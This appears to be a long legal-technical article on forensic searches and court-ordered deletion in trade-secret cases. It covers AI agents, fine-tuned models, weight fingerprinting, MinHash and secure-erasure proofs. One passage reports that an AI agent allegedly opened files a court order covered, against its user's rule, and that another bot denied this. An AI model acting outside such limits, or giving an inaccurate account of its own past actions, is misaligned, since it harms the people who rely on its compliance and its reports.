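A magistrate judge often can't make the final decision on contempt. In *Velasquez v. Sherman* (2024), for example, a federal magistrate judge in the Eastern District of California certified the facts and recommended that the court hold a witness in contempt. Faegre Drinker's August 5 account of the Capconvert ruling mentions no penalty against Brown.

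### What happened on February 26

The device may matter because it was still unresolved in May whether an AI agent had opened Capconvert's files. The court's record contained a document, apparently a prompt for an AI agent, which set out "the most important rule you have" and told the agent that it had broken the rule on February 26, 2026, and that this "nearly destroyed Ben's career". Brown said he had meant to make it "abundantly clear" to any agent he worked with that it must not open Capconvert's files. But another bot allegedly "disputed" that any agent had done so. Tushnet expected that finding out would take lawyers many expensive hours.

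Neither Brown's prompt nor the second bot's denial is good evidence of what happened. The prompt suggests that Brown believed an agent had opened the files, or at least wanted his agents to proceed as if one had. The denial is even weaker evidence, because a language model has no built-in record of its earlier sessions. When asked what it did last month, it generates an answer from the text it has been given. Without the relevant log, it may wrongly deny that the files were opened, and if it has read Brown's prompt, it may wrongly say that they were.

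Courts already have reason to distrust records that nobody can vouch for. The judge in the G6 case refused to rely on meeting transcripts from the AI service Otter.ai because neither side seemed to understand how the service worked or how accurate it was.

System logs are better because ordinary software writes them as events happen. Suppose an agent downloaded a Capconvert spreadsheet at 9:14 that morning. An examiner might find three records:

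| Record | Who keeps it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's commands | Brown | An instruction to open the file, with its name |
| Storage log | The cloud storage company | The account that downloaded the file, at 9:14 |
| Request log | The company hosting the model | A request seconds later, long enough to contain the spreadsheet |

Brown could have edited the first record, as could an agent with permission to change files on his computer, but he could not easily have changed the other two. If the agent had instead read a copy already on the laptop, the storage company would have no record of it, and the examiner would depend more on the laptop.

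### Examining a set of agents

An examiner can begin with an image of the computer, as in *Ameriwood*, but a running agent keeps some of its work in temporary memory, which is lost when the computer loses power. The examiner should therefore disconnect the computer from the network and copy that memory before switching it off. The next step is to check the agent's scheduled jobs, some of which may be on rented servers or automation websites, where they will keep running after the computer is switched off. Comparing the schedule with the logs shows what ran after the date of the order.

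An agent reaches other accounts with stored credentials, often keys that let a program in without a password. A working key to a folder of Capconvert's documents proves that the agent could have read them, but not that it did. Changing an account's password does not always cancel its keys, so the examiner has to check that each key no longer works. Keys can also reveal accounts that the defendant left off the device list.

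People can be unusually frank in saved prompts. In Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, the hospitality company Dorsia alleges that an engineer planned his move to a rival in a Claude account that Dorsia paid for. He allegedly ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can summarise a secret in seconds and export it in a form that looks nothing like the original. Hash and keyword searches may miss the summary, but the conversation that produced it may still include the original document.

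Many agents also save notes for later sessions or pass them to other agents. The law firm Shumaker, in *Chatty Chatbots*, writes that agents "hoard and forward context". This is probably too sweeping, but passing notes between agents affects how the word *prompted* applies. If one agent summarises a Capconvert document and sends the summary to a second agent, someone has arguably prompted the second agent with Capconvert's information too. The examiner would have to follow the notes from agent to agent.

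An examiner can easily miss a document index. To let an agent search a large collection, software typically splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To answer a question, the software finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds their text to the prompt. A 20,000-word strategy document split into 250-word passages becomes 80 entries. If Brown deleted the original, all 80 could remain in the index, and none would match the document's hash value. The examiner has to search the text in the index, delete the matching entries and their numbers, and then check whether a scheduled job rebuilds the index from a backup.

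If Signyl fine-tuned a model through an outside company, that company may hold the weights and give Signyl only a name for calling the model. An examiner can list the fine-tuned models in the account, match each to its training file, and look for later models built from it. After a deletion, the examiner can call the model by name and confirm that the call fails, which shows that Signyl can no longer use the model through that account. Only the hosting company can confirm that it has erased the weights.

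The host may also have copies of the prompts, answers and uploaded files. Proskauer warns that outside AI services may train on what customers enter, in which case Capconvert's information could affect a model that Signyl does not control. An examiner cannot image the host's servers, so the practical course is usually to have the defendant export the account's records under supervision and to ask the host for its logs and data retention rules. Both steps should happen before anyone closes the account, because closing it may trigger automatic deletion. Other services can hold material too. In Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes*, an advisory firm alleges that an employee recorded confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app before she left for a competitor.

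### The April injunction on destroying data

Six weeks before the Capconvert injunction, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers by having people mark or write examples for models to learn from. According to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), the judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying confidential information they had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring one of the plaintiff's employees.

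The description fits Scale AI's suit against Mercor, though it could be another case. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reported Scale's allegation that Eugene Ling, a former manager, downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. Mercor said it never accessed the drive and had offered to have Ling destroy the files. According to Gizmodo, Scale objected that this would eliminate crucial evidence. If this is the same case, the ban on destruction resolved that objection in Scale's favor.

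In Mealey's summary, the April order protects the data, with no mention of agents or models, whereas the order against Brown covers anything made with the data. A ban on destruction preserves the evidence, but it can leave the files with the people accused of taking them unless an examiner takes custody.

The two kinds of order are hard to reconcile when an agent is still running. Deleting the agent would certainly destroy evidence, but leaving everything alone may destroy it too, because some agents replace old notes with shorter summaries and many systems delete logs after a few weeks. To comply with both, the defendant would have to stop the agents at once and leave their files, indexes and fine-tuned models in place for an examiner to copy and seal.

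## What the examinations established, and where the cases differ

No public account describes a completed examination of Brown's device, and cases like his are common. The table lists the main cases. It adds *Free Country*, the clearest public example of a neutral expert removing files, and splits *Waymo v. Uber* into two entries because the judge's 2017 order and the review after the settlement had different aims.

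| Case | Who chose the examiner | Who set the scope | Reference set | Derived material | Who confirmed the result | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cisco v. Huawei* (2003–04) | Both companies | Both companies | Cisco's source code | Yes | The neutral expert, according to Cisco | Copied routines; first replacement rejected |
| *Ameriwood* (2006–07) | Both sides | The court; the parties agreed search terms | None, only search terms | No | The court | Disk scrubbing and mass deletion |
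| *Genworth* (2010) | Both sides, with the judge's approval | The judge; the defendants listed the devices | None | No | Nobody named | None in the order, which preceded the examination |
| *Gallagher* (2016) | The defendants | The judge; the parties agreed most search terms | Search terms | Yes | The defendants' expert; the court for disputes | Not published |
| *Free Country* (2016) | The court | The court | Files identified as the plaintiff's | Not stated | The neutral expert | Nearly 50,000 files, then removed |
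| *Waymo v. Uber*, order (2017) | Uber investigated itself; Waymo's expert could inspect | The judge | Waymo's record of 14,000 downloads | Yes | A special master and the judge | None reported on Uber's servers; copies with outside firms, according to Waymo |
| *Waymo v. Uber*, review (2018–19) | Both companies | Both companies | Not published | Yes | The neutral expert | Adverse findings on some software functions |
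| *Apple v. Rivos* (2024) | Not published | Both companies | Not published | Not published | Presumably Apple | Not published |
| *xAI v. Li* (2025) | Not specified | The judge; Li had to list locations | xAI's own files | Yes | xAI | None reported |
| *Capconvert v. Brown* (2026) | Not reported | The court | Capconvert's information | Yes, including AI agents | The court | Brown admitted that agents kept using the files |

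Recent orders cover much more derived material than *Ameriwood* did, but there is little new public evidence that anyone can check for it. The only experts known to have found derived material are the two that the companies hired jointly, one for Huawei's routers and one for Uber's software. Both could compare one company's product with the other's technology, which gave them much more to work with than a list of search terms gives an examiner.

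### What the examiners did well

Examiners were best at exposing destruction. They need no reference set for this, since a scrubbing program leaves much the same traces whatever it erases. In *Advantacare v. Access IV*, an early example from California, former employees had set up a competing company, and the court let the plaintiffs copy the defendants' computers (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004). The plaintiffs' forensic expert found that after the court's order someone had searched for deletion software and used BC Wipe to delete more than 13,000 files. Another 100 files had been deleted within hours of the handover.

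Findings like these give a judge something definite to punish, as in *Ameriwood*.

Examiners could also remove known files from known places, and some judges have relied on this. Besides *Free Country*, Cundiff and colleagues cite *Williams-Sonoma v. Arhaus* (2015), in which a federal court in Tennessee refused to impose broad restrictions on the defendants' activities. An earlier court-ordered quarantine had already cut off their access to the files, and the judge thought whatever the employee still remembered was unlikely to be a trade secret.

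The experts who reviewed Huawei's and Uber's products reported against companies that had helped choose them, which is harder to do. Two cases are a small sample, but they are decent evidence that a neutral expert will report bad news to a paying client.

Removal has a worse record. The first attempt failed in all three disputes where someone checked it and the outcome became public. In *Cisco v. Huawei*, the expert rejected Huawei's first replacement code. In TCDI's case involving an unnamed manufacturer, a court found the first clean-up insufficient. In *Advantacare*, the court ordered the defendants to permanently delete the plaintiffs' files and to let the plaintiffs image the drives again. The plaintiffs' expert found thousands of confidential files still there.

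The *Advantacare* defendants said they could not be sure of deleting everything because the plaintiffs had never identified the files by name, directory and computer. The judge rejected this, citing their bad faith from the start of the case, ordered them to pay $20,000, and planned to tell the jury that it could hold the deletions against them. The excuse might deserve more sympathy coming from an honest defendant, since nobody can reliably delete files that haven't been identified.

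### What lay outside the search

None of these examinations could prove that no copy existed outside the search scope. Finding no trace of another device in a forensic image doesn't show that no other device existed. A copy might have been on McMullan's discarded computer, on Levandowski's laptops or in Li's locked account, and no examiner is known to have searched any of them.

A forensic examiner can search and wipe a defendant's devices, but not the defendant's memory. In *First Western v. Malamed* (2016), a Colorado case that Cundiff and colleagues also cite, the defendant had kept a confidential customer list and said he could recreate something similar from public sources or his own memory. The judge concluded that he remembered trade secrets whether or not he still had any files, and granted an injunction.

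### Why the public cases are a skewed sample

A defendant who wipes a drive is likely to appear in a published opinion about sanctions. When an examiner finds the files, removes them and satisfies the owner, the parties usually settle and say little. Cisco and Huawei agreed on a process for reviewing the modified products and, according to Converge Digest, kept all other terms confidential. Gallagher and Apple also settled without publishing what the examiners had found. Cundiff and colleagues note that public orders setting up early removal are scarcer than orders to hand over documents or digital copies as evidence.

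A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 20 of 100 examinations find wiping and the other 80 find no problems. If 15 of the examinations that found wiping and four of the others are reported publicly, a reader will see wiping in 15 of 19 cases, or 79%, when the true rate is 20%.

The public record can also undercount failures. An examination that missed a copy looks like a successful one unless the copy turns up later, so some of the quiet settlements may be failures that neither side knows about. The three failed removals are unrepresentative too, because courts tend to order a second examination when they already distrust someone. The record is good evidence of what can go wrong, but nobody can use it to estimate how often examinations succeed.

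### How much a clean search proves

A search that finds no copy lowers the probability that one remains, but can't reduce it to zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the reduction. Let *p* be the probability before the search that the defendant still has a copy, and let *q* be the probability that the search would find a copy if there is one.

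A search can come back clean in two ways. Either a copy exists and the examiner misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or no copy exists, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pq*. The probability that a copy remains after a clean search is therefore:

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose the judge thinks there is an even chance that the defendant has kept a copy, so *p* is 0.5. The search covers 80% of the places where the copy might be and has a 90% chance of recognising it there, so *q* is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Out of 100 such defendants, 50 would have a copy, and the examiner would find 36 of those copies and miss 14. The other 50 defendants would have nothing to find, so there would be 64 clean reports, of which 14 would be wrong. The probability that a copy remains after a clean report is therefore 14/64, or about 22%.

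If coverage and detection are both 99%, *q* is about 0.98 and the remaining probability falls to about 2%. The starting point matters as much as the search:

| Probability of a copy before the search | After a clean search, *q* = 0.72 | After a clean search, *q* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 22% | 2% |
| 90% | 72% | 15% |

A judge who has caught a defendant lying about a computer should probably start near the bottom row, where even an excellent search leaves a fair amount of doubt.

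In the 22% example, perfect detection would lower the figure only to 17%, because a fifth of the possible places would still be unsearched. Raising coverage to 99% and leaving detection at 90% would lower it to about 10%. An owner with a limited budget may therefore gain more from tracking down one more laptop than from buying better software to search the laptops already in hand.

The formula rests on three assumptions, and real cases strain all of them.

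The formula assumes there is at most one copy. A careless defendant with several copies in unrelated places is more likely to be caught, so a search that finds nothing would be more reassuring in that case. But many examinations find and remove some copies, and the formula does not cover whether another remains.

It also assumes no false matches. In practice, someone has to rule on disputed matches before anyone can call the search clean, and a wrong ruling could leave a stolen file in place.

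The most doubtful assumption is that coverage is unrelated to where a dishonest party would keep the copy. Suppose the search covers 80% of the defendant's devices, but the defendant knows which ones and has only a 10% chance of leaving the copy on any of them. Then *q* is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and a clean search lowers the probability that the defendant kept a copy only from 50% to 48%. The defendants in *Genworth* created roughly this situation when they had their own consultant image computers that nobody had used during the alleged copying.

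An examiner also cannot measure coverage, because that would require knowing every place a copy could be. The percentages are useful for comparing search plans, but an examiner who told a court there was a 2% chance that a copy remained would be claiming more than anyone could know.

### What can raise confidence besides searching

A sworn list of locations mainly makes the search more complete. It prompts an honest defendant to remember devices such as an old phone in a drawer, and it gives the examiner something to check against serial numbers and login records. A dishonest defendant can still leave a device off, as McMullan's testimony suggests, but then risks punishment for the false statement as well as for keeping the copy.

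Penalties work earlier, by making the defendant less likely to keep a copy. Their effect depends on *q*, the chance of getting caught. If *q* is 0.09, a $20,000 penalty has an expected cost of $1,800, less than many customer lists are worth. Default judgment is a much bigger threat, though it did not stop Ameriwood's former employees from running Window Washer. Judges are also reluctant to use their strongest powers. When Waymo asked for contempt findings in 2017, Alsup was reluctant to make any, though he left open the possibility of informing jurors of Uber's misconduct, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

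Repeat inspections help only a little if they cover the same devices. In the 22% example, a second search with the same coverage and an independent 90% chance of detection would lower the figure only to about 17%, because a copy that survived the first search is most likely on a device that neither search covers. A second inspection helps more if it covers new places, or if it comes with little warning after the defendant has gone back to work. It can also reveal that material was not properly deleted, as it did in *Advantacare*.

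Insiders can reveal information that a list of devices leaves out. Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee, sent the company's leadership a resignation email on April 14, 2017. On May 5, his lawyer sent a 37-page letter to one of Uber's in-house lawyers. Across the two documents, Jacobs and his lawyer accused Uber of hacking, corporate espionage and deliberately destroying evidence. Some of the allegations seemed to bear directly on Waymo's case. On May 11, Alsup ordered Uber to account for Waymo's files.

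Uber reached a confidential settlement with Jacobs, and months of evidence-gathering in the lawsuit turned up no mention of him. Alsup learned of the allegations on November 22, when federal prosecutors who had interviewed Jacobs in a criminal investigation wrote to the court. Alsup postponed the trial to give Waymo time to investigate. The allegations were unproven, and he later warned that he would exclude evidence that vilified Uber without proving much else. Waymo got this lead only because of the criminal investigation. An order could make such reports less dependent on luck by telling employees that they may contact the examiner directly, whatever confidentiality agreements they have signed.

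Insiders are more valuable when more people know about a hidden copy. If ten employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Silence from all ten would then lower the 22% to about 14%, provided that their willingness to talk is unrelated to whether the search would have found the copy. Insiders can't help when a former employee keeps a flash drive at home and tells nobody.

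## Searching an AI developer's systems for weights and training data

The files in the earlier cases were mostly documents, drawings and source code. Suppose a court orders an AI developer to destroy a rival's stolen language model and the text collection used to train it. The model consists of 70 billion *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which someone can load to run it. At two bytes a weight, a common precision, they take up 140 gigabytes. Rounding them to four bits each leaves a usable model of 35 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive and takes about a minute to copy at 500 megabytes a second. The text might take up 10 terabytes, which still fits on one large hard disk.

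### Where the copies would be

Copies multiply in ordinary work, without anyone trying to hide them.

| Place | What may be there | Difficulty for the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Pieces of the model, spread over many chips and local disks | No single machine may hold a whole copy |
| Checkpoints | Copies saved at intervals if the developer trained the model further | There may be hundreds, all slightly different |
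| Object storage (bulk file storage) | The main copies of the weights and text | Old versions and replicas can survive a deletion |
| Backups | Everything in storage on the backup date | Restoring a backup brings deleted files back |
| Serving machines | A copy on each machine or group of machines that answers users | Machines start and stop automatically |
| Staff devices | Four-bit copies for tests, samples of the text | People forget about them |
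| Cloud providers | Snapshots, replicas and logs | The developer may not be able to see or erase them |
| Customers | Copies that they run on their own hardware | They may not be parties to the case |

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A checkpoint of this model could approach a terabyte, because the training program also saves several running figures for every weight so that it can resume after a crash. During training, each chip holds only part of the model, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a "shard". An examiner who imaged one machine might therefore get a fragment that can't run on its own.

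Chip memory is probably the examiner's smallest concern, since it empties when the power goes off. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) also describes how NVIDIA's chips overwrite memory that a program has released, including in a protected mode called confidential computing. But that mode can make a search harder because it keeps the cloud provider from reading a customer's work, so the provider may be unable to tell the examiner which model is running on its machines. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory even in this mode, but an access control protects them, so the examiner would have to reach them from the developer's side.

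### What carries over from the search of a laptop

The developer still has to give a sworn list of locations, the examiner preserves evidence before deleting anything, and a second search follows the deletion. Staff laptops need the same forensic images as in *Ameriwood*, and USB records can still reveal a missing drive.

Imaging everything else is impractical. A developer might have 50 petabytes in storage, about 1,500 times the 33 terabytes that TCDI's manufacturer started with. If a cloud provider holds the data on shared disks, the examiner also can't search the disks' freed space for deleted files. The examiner has to work from inventories of stored files with their sizes and dates, logs of who read the files, and the provider's bills.

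The bills are useful because, like Charles Schwab's emails in *Genworth*, they come from an outsider. But the examiner needs a separate bill for each storage account, because 140 gigabytes is 0.0003% of 50 petabytes, too small to notice in a combined total.

A backup system may be unable to remove a single file from an old archive. The parties may then have to let the archive expire on schedule while the examiner checks that nobody restores the model from it.

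The copy that the examiner seals and keeps as evidence is also riskier than it was in *Gallagher*, because anyone who steals it gets a complete working model. The examiner could encrypt the copy and split the key between the developer and the rival, so that neither can open it alone.

### Recognising weights that someone has changed

A hash value works well for identifying an unaltered weight file, and the file's size isn't much of an obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski, 2025) proposes running integrity checks on the same chips that run the model, which can be fast enough even for models over 100 gigabytes.

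Ordinary engineering work can change a weights file so that its hash no longer matches the original's. The number 1 is 3F80 in one common 16-bit format and 3C00 in another, so converting between them changes the file without meaningfully changing the model. Compression and further training also change the file. If someone has only split the file or renamed its parts, the examiner can still find matches by hashing each table of weights separately.

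For the other changes, the examiner has to compare the numbers themselves. One measure is the cosine, which similarity searches also apply to word counts. Here is an invented example with four weights. A four-bit format allows 16 values, and rounding to the nearest 0.2 imitates its effect:

| | Weights | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | 0.82, −0.41, 0.13, −0.77 | 1 |
| Rounded copy | 0.8, −0.4, 0.2, −0.8 | 0.998 |
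| Unrelated model | 0.30, 0.65, −0.52, −0.10 | −0.01 |

An unrelated model could score high by luck on four weights, but this is practically impossible with half a million because the positive and negative products cancel out.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads samples from fixed positions in each table of weights. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte copy.

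*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to calculate how likely a match is to be a coincidence, which a judge can't learn from a cosine. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *hidden units*, each with its own row of weights. The developer fills these rows with random numbers before training, so the order of the units is arbitrary. If two models started from separate random numbers, there is no reason for unit 1 in one to resemble unit 1 in the other.

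The test goes as follows:

1. Pair each hidden unit in the first model with a unit in the second, choosing the pairs so that the rows are as similar as possible overall.
2. Check whether the paired units are in the same positions.
3. Calculate how often chance alone would produce such good agreement. This probability is the *p-value*.
4. Combine the results from all the layers.

With only ten units, random matching would put every pair in the right position once in 3.6 million attempts. Real layers have so many units that the p-value for a copied model can be too small for a computer's usual number format to represent.

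Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 models, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model had started with Llama 2 and trained it on a further 750 billion *tokens* (words or fragments of words). A separate trial, even closer to the example, confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, shares its origin with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

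The developer could try to hide the model by shuffling its hidden units. If it shuffles all the connected tables in the same way, the model gives exactly the same answers, but a position-by-position comparison fails. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. It pairs the units twice, using two sets of internal signals that any shuffle must rearrange identically, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The test still worked after they replaced a layer's main block and retrained it from scratch, one layer at a time. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results were spread about as evenly as chance predicts.

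Adding noise to a copied model's weights does little to hide their origin. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added random noise as large as the weights to Llama-3.2-3B's *embedding table*, which holds a row of numbers for each token. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, but their method still matched it to the original almost perfectly.

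They also replaced another model's embedding table with a newly trained one that used a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the comparison showed no significant match, but by 3.3 billion the match was overwhelming. An examiner who compared only embedding tables could therefore miss a stolen model soon after such a change. Comparing the other tables too would be a sensible precaution, since they came from the original model.

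### How far to trust a match

Zhang and Goldstein report no errors on LeaFBench, a public set of test cases. Bin Adil and Aamir report no false matches in 107 comparisons and the correct parent for all 13 derived models. These results are good, but the trials were small. Even if Bin Adil and Aamir's comparisons were independent, their results would be consistent with a true false-match rate of up to 2.8% and with missing a fifth of stolen models. The comparisons reuse the same models, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

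Bin Adil and Aamir set their tool to avoid false accusations, and it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. That suits a public tool, but an examiner verifying a deletion should worry more about missing a copy. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers built it by stacking layers from Mistral-7B, but Zhang and Goldstein's method traced SOLAR's layers to the first 24 and last 24 of Mistral's. An examiner should therefore run more than one test and follow up any file that one of them can't classify.

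Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that several older methods recognised models with a shared base but often confused different-sized models from the same series with unrelated ones. This hardly affects the search for the stolen model, because a converted or further-trained copy shares the stolen model's base.

Two models can also share an origin without theft. If the rival and the developer both legitimately built their models from Llama, the models will match Llama and each other. The examiner would have to subtract Llama's weights from both and compare what each company had added. Bin Adil and Aamir used a similar subtraction to work out the makeup of blended models. For one blend with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, they recovered all three to within about one percentage point. But they had to know which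 models to test, and their tool still did not certify that the model was a blend.

A match doesn't give the direction of copying either. Dates and access logs have to settle which company had the weights first.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) concluded that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the evidence included a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, and Huawei denied the claim. In the July 2025 dispute, no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis, and people argued about the number for days before someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. An examiner's report should include that comparison from the start.

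Sometimes the examiner can't get the weights, for example when a customer runs the model on its own machines and only lets the examiner query it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests based on a model's behaviour. They require the original owner's training data, which the rival could supply here. They also require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models, so they are a last resort.

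All the weight comparisons miss a model trained from scratch on the stolen model's answers, because it inherits no weights.

### Finding the training text

The developer may have cleaned the stolen text, cut it into passages, mixed it with other text and converted it to tokens. Each step changes the files' hashes. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared two methods on 13,197 messages people had sent to a chatbot. Exact matching identified 5.8% as duplicates, while near-duplicate matching identified 31.3%.

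Tokenised text is a list of integers, so the examiner first needs the developer's *tokeniser*, the program that made the list, to turn it back into words. The examiner can then break each document into overlapping runs of words, called *shingles*. With three-word shingles, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on a mat" have four each and share two. Together they contain six different shingles, so their *Jaccard similarity* is 2/6, or 0.33. Small edits lower the similarity of longer documents much less. Changing one word in the middle of a 1,000-word page only lowers it to about 0.99.

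Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long with billions of them. The usual shortcut is *MinHash*:

1. Compute a hash of every shingle in a document and keep only the smallest.
2. Repeat this with, say, 64 different hash formulas to get a signature of 64 numbers.
3. Divide the signature into bands of a few numbers each.
4. Compare two documents in full only if all the numbers in at least one band agree.

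This works because the smallest hash among both documents' shingles is equally likely to come from any of those shingles. The two documents' smallest hashes match only if both documents contain that shingle, so the chance of a match equals the documents' Jaccard similarity. If the similarity is *s* and there are *b* bands of *r* numbers, the chance of picking out a pair is 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.

The choice of bands makes a big difference. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of old Polish text, uses 8 bands of 8 numbers. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of 8, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) uses 16 bands of 4. The formula gives these chances of picking out a pair (*SomaliWeb v1* prints slightly lower figures for its own setting):

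| Similarity | 8 bands of 8 | 14 bands of 8 | 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Developers use MinHash to remove near-duplicates from their own data, where missing a quarter of the borderline pairs does little harm. An examiner trying to find every stolen document should use a more sensitive setting, such as 16 bands of 4 hashes, even though it produces more false matches to check.

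Even that setting fails when the developer has split the documents. If a 10,000-word report is cut into ten pieces, each piece contains about a tenth of the report's shingles, so its similarity to the whole is only about 0.1. The examiner should instead measure *containment*, the share of a piece's shingles that occur in the original, which is 100% for an unedited piece. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a containment check after near-duplicate removal found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents were at least half contained in other text.

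Filtering hinders the search less, because the documents that remain are still recognisable. If 1% of the developer's training documents came from the stolen collection, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Removing them all is much harder, since the examiner has to check every document. *SEDD* (2025) calls MinHash the de facto standard for this kind of work but warns that it requires a lot of computing. *FOLD* (2026) reports a method that still found most near-duplicates and kept a steady speed as collections grew.

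A bigger problem is that both companies probably collected much of the same public web. A news article in both collections is weak evidence of theft, and the developer may be entitled to keep a copy that it downloaded itself. Text that the rival paid people to write would be better evidence, as would mistakes that the rival's cleaning software made, which resemble the comments and spacing that identified Cisco's code. The rival may also have planted unique sentences in its data to detect copying. For ordinary web pages, the examiner may have to rely on download logs.

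A developer could also have a language model paraphrase all of the text. The new text might share almost no shingles with the old, so the examiner would have to search for similar meaning instead, which would produce many more false matches.

### Proving that a device is empty

Searching every device for the model is slow and can miss it. Cryptographers have developed an alternative, in which the device proves that its memory is full of other data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced this approach for small sensors that might contain malicious software.

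In this protocol, a trusted computer sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory. Random data can't be compressed, so an honest device has no room left for its old contents. The device then has to return a short code computed from the data and a secret key.

The device must not receive the key before the rest of the random data. Otherwise it could compute the code as the data arrived, discard each piece after using it, and keep its old contents. Perito and Tsudik therefore use the last few bits of the random data as the key. The device can't start computing the code until it has received all the data, so it has to store the data in the meantime.

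The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware and that the device gets no outside help. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds. At 200 megabytes a second, filling a one-terabyte drive would take about 83 minutes, which is acceptable.

The verifier can also save computing time by having the device prove that it holds some randomly chosen blocks rather than all of them. Even the 35-gigabyte version of the stolen model would occupy 3.5% of a one-terabyte drive, so a check of 200 random blocks would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that held part of the model.

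Tests of the idea have been very small so far. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua ran seven protocols on three cheap microcontrollers and erased between 2 and 8 kilobytes, usually in seconds. The 35-gigabyte model is more than four million times larger than 8 kilobytes. Three of the protocols guaranteed that only 90% of the memory was erased in these tests. On a one-terabyte drive, the other 10% could hold two complete four-bit copies of the model and most of a third.

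A developer who had tampered with a solid-state drive's internal software could also hide the model in the drive's spare memory cells and still pass the erasure check. Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that these protocols aren't designed to stop advanced laboratory techniques from recovering erased data.

In a data centre, the most serious weakness of memory-erasure protocols is that another machine can help the device being tested. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can trivially defeat most of these protocols if another machine computes the answer for it. Their own protocols prevent this by timing the device's replies, since a distant helper would take longer. But in a data centre the helper may be a metre away on a fast network, and the delay may be too short to detect, so the examiner would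 do better to unplug the device's network cable.

None of this applies to a copy on another device. Before the test, an engineer could copy the model to a pocket drive, let the server pass legitimately, and copy the model back that evening. Testing every server at once would prevent the developer from moving the model among them, but not from keeping it on an unlisted drive. The proof is most useful for a server that has to stay in service, whereas an examiner who has the pocket drive can more simply shred it.

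Other cryptographic proofs have the same gap. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that someone has correctly altered a model to remove the influence of certain data, but the proof does not show whether an archived copy of the earlier model remains on the device.

An examiner could instead watch for later use of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that chips could occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared computing and finding undeclared computing as separate problems, and proposes chip features, network monitors and whistleblower programmes, among other methods. But those methods are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the four-bit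 model can run on a single large chip and a copy stored offline uses none.

### Letting the examiner in

An examiner with enough access to find the stolen model could also see the developer's unreleased models, training data and methods. For a leading developer, these may be worth more than anything that was stolen from its rival.

Courts have already dealt with part of this problem in copyright suits against OpenAI. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, lawyers for a group of authors wanted to know what text had gone into the company's models, and the two sides agreed on an inspection protocol. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted it. The authors' representatives would view the data in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. Futurism reported that the room was at OpenAI's headquarters in San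 Francisco and that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view its training data.

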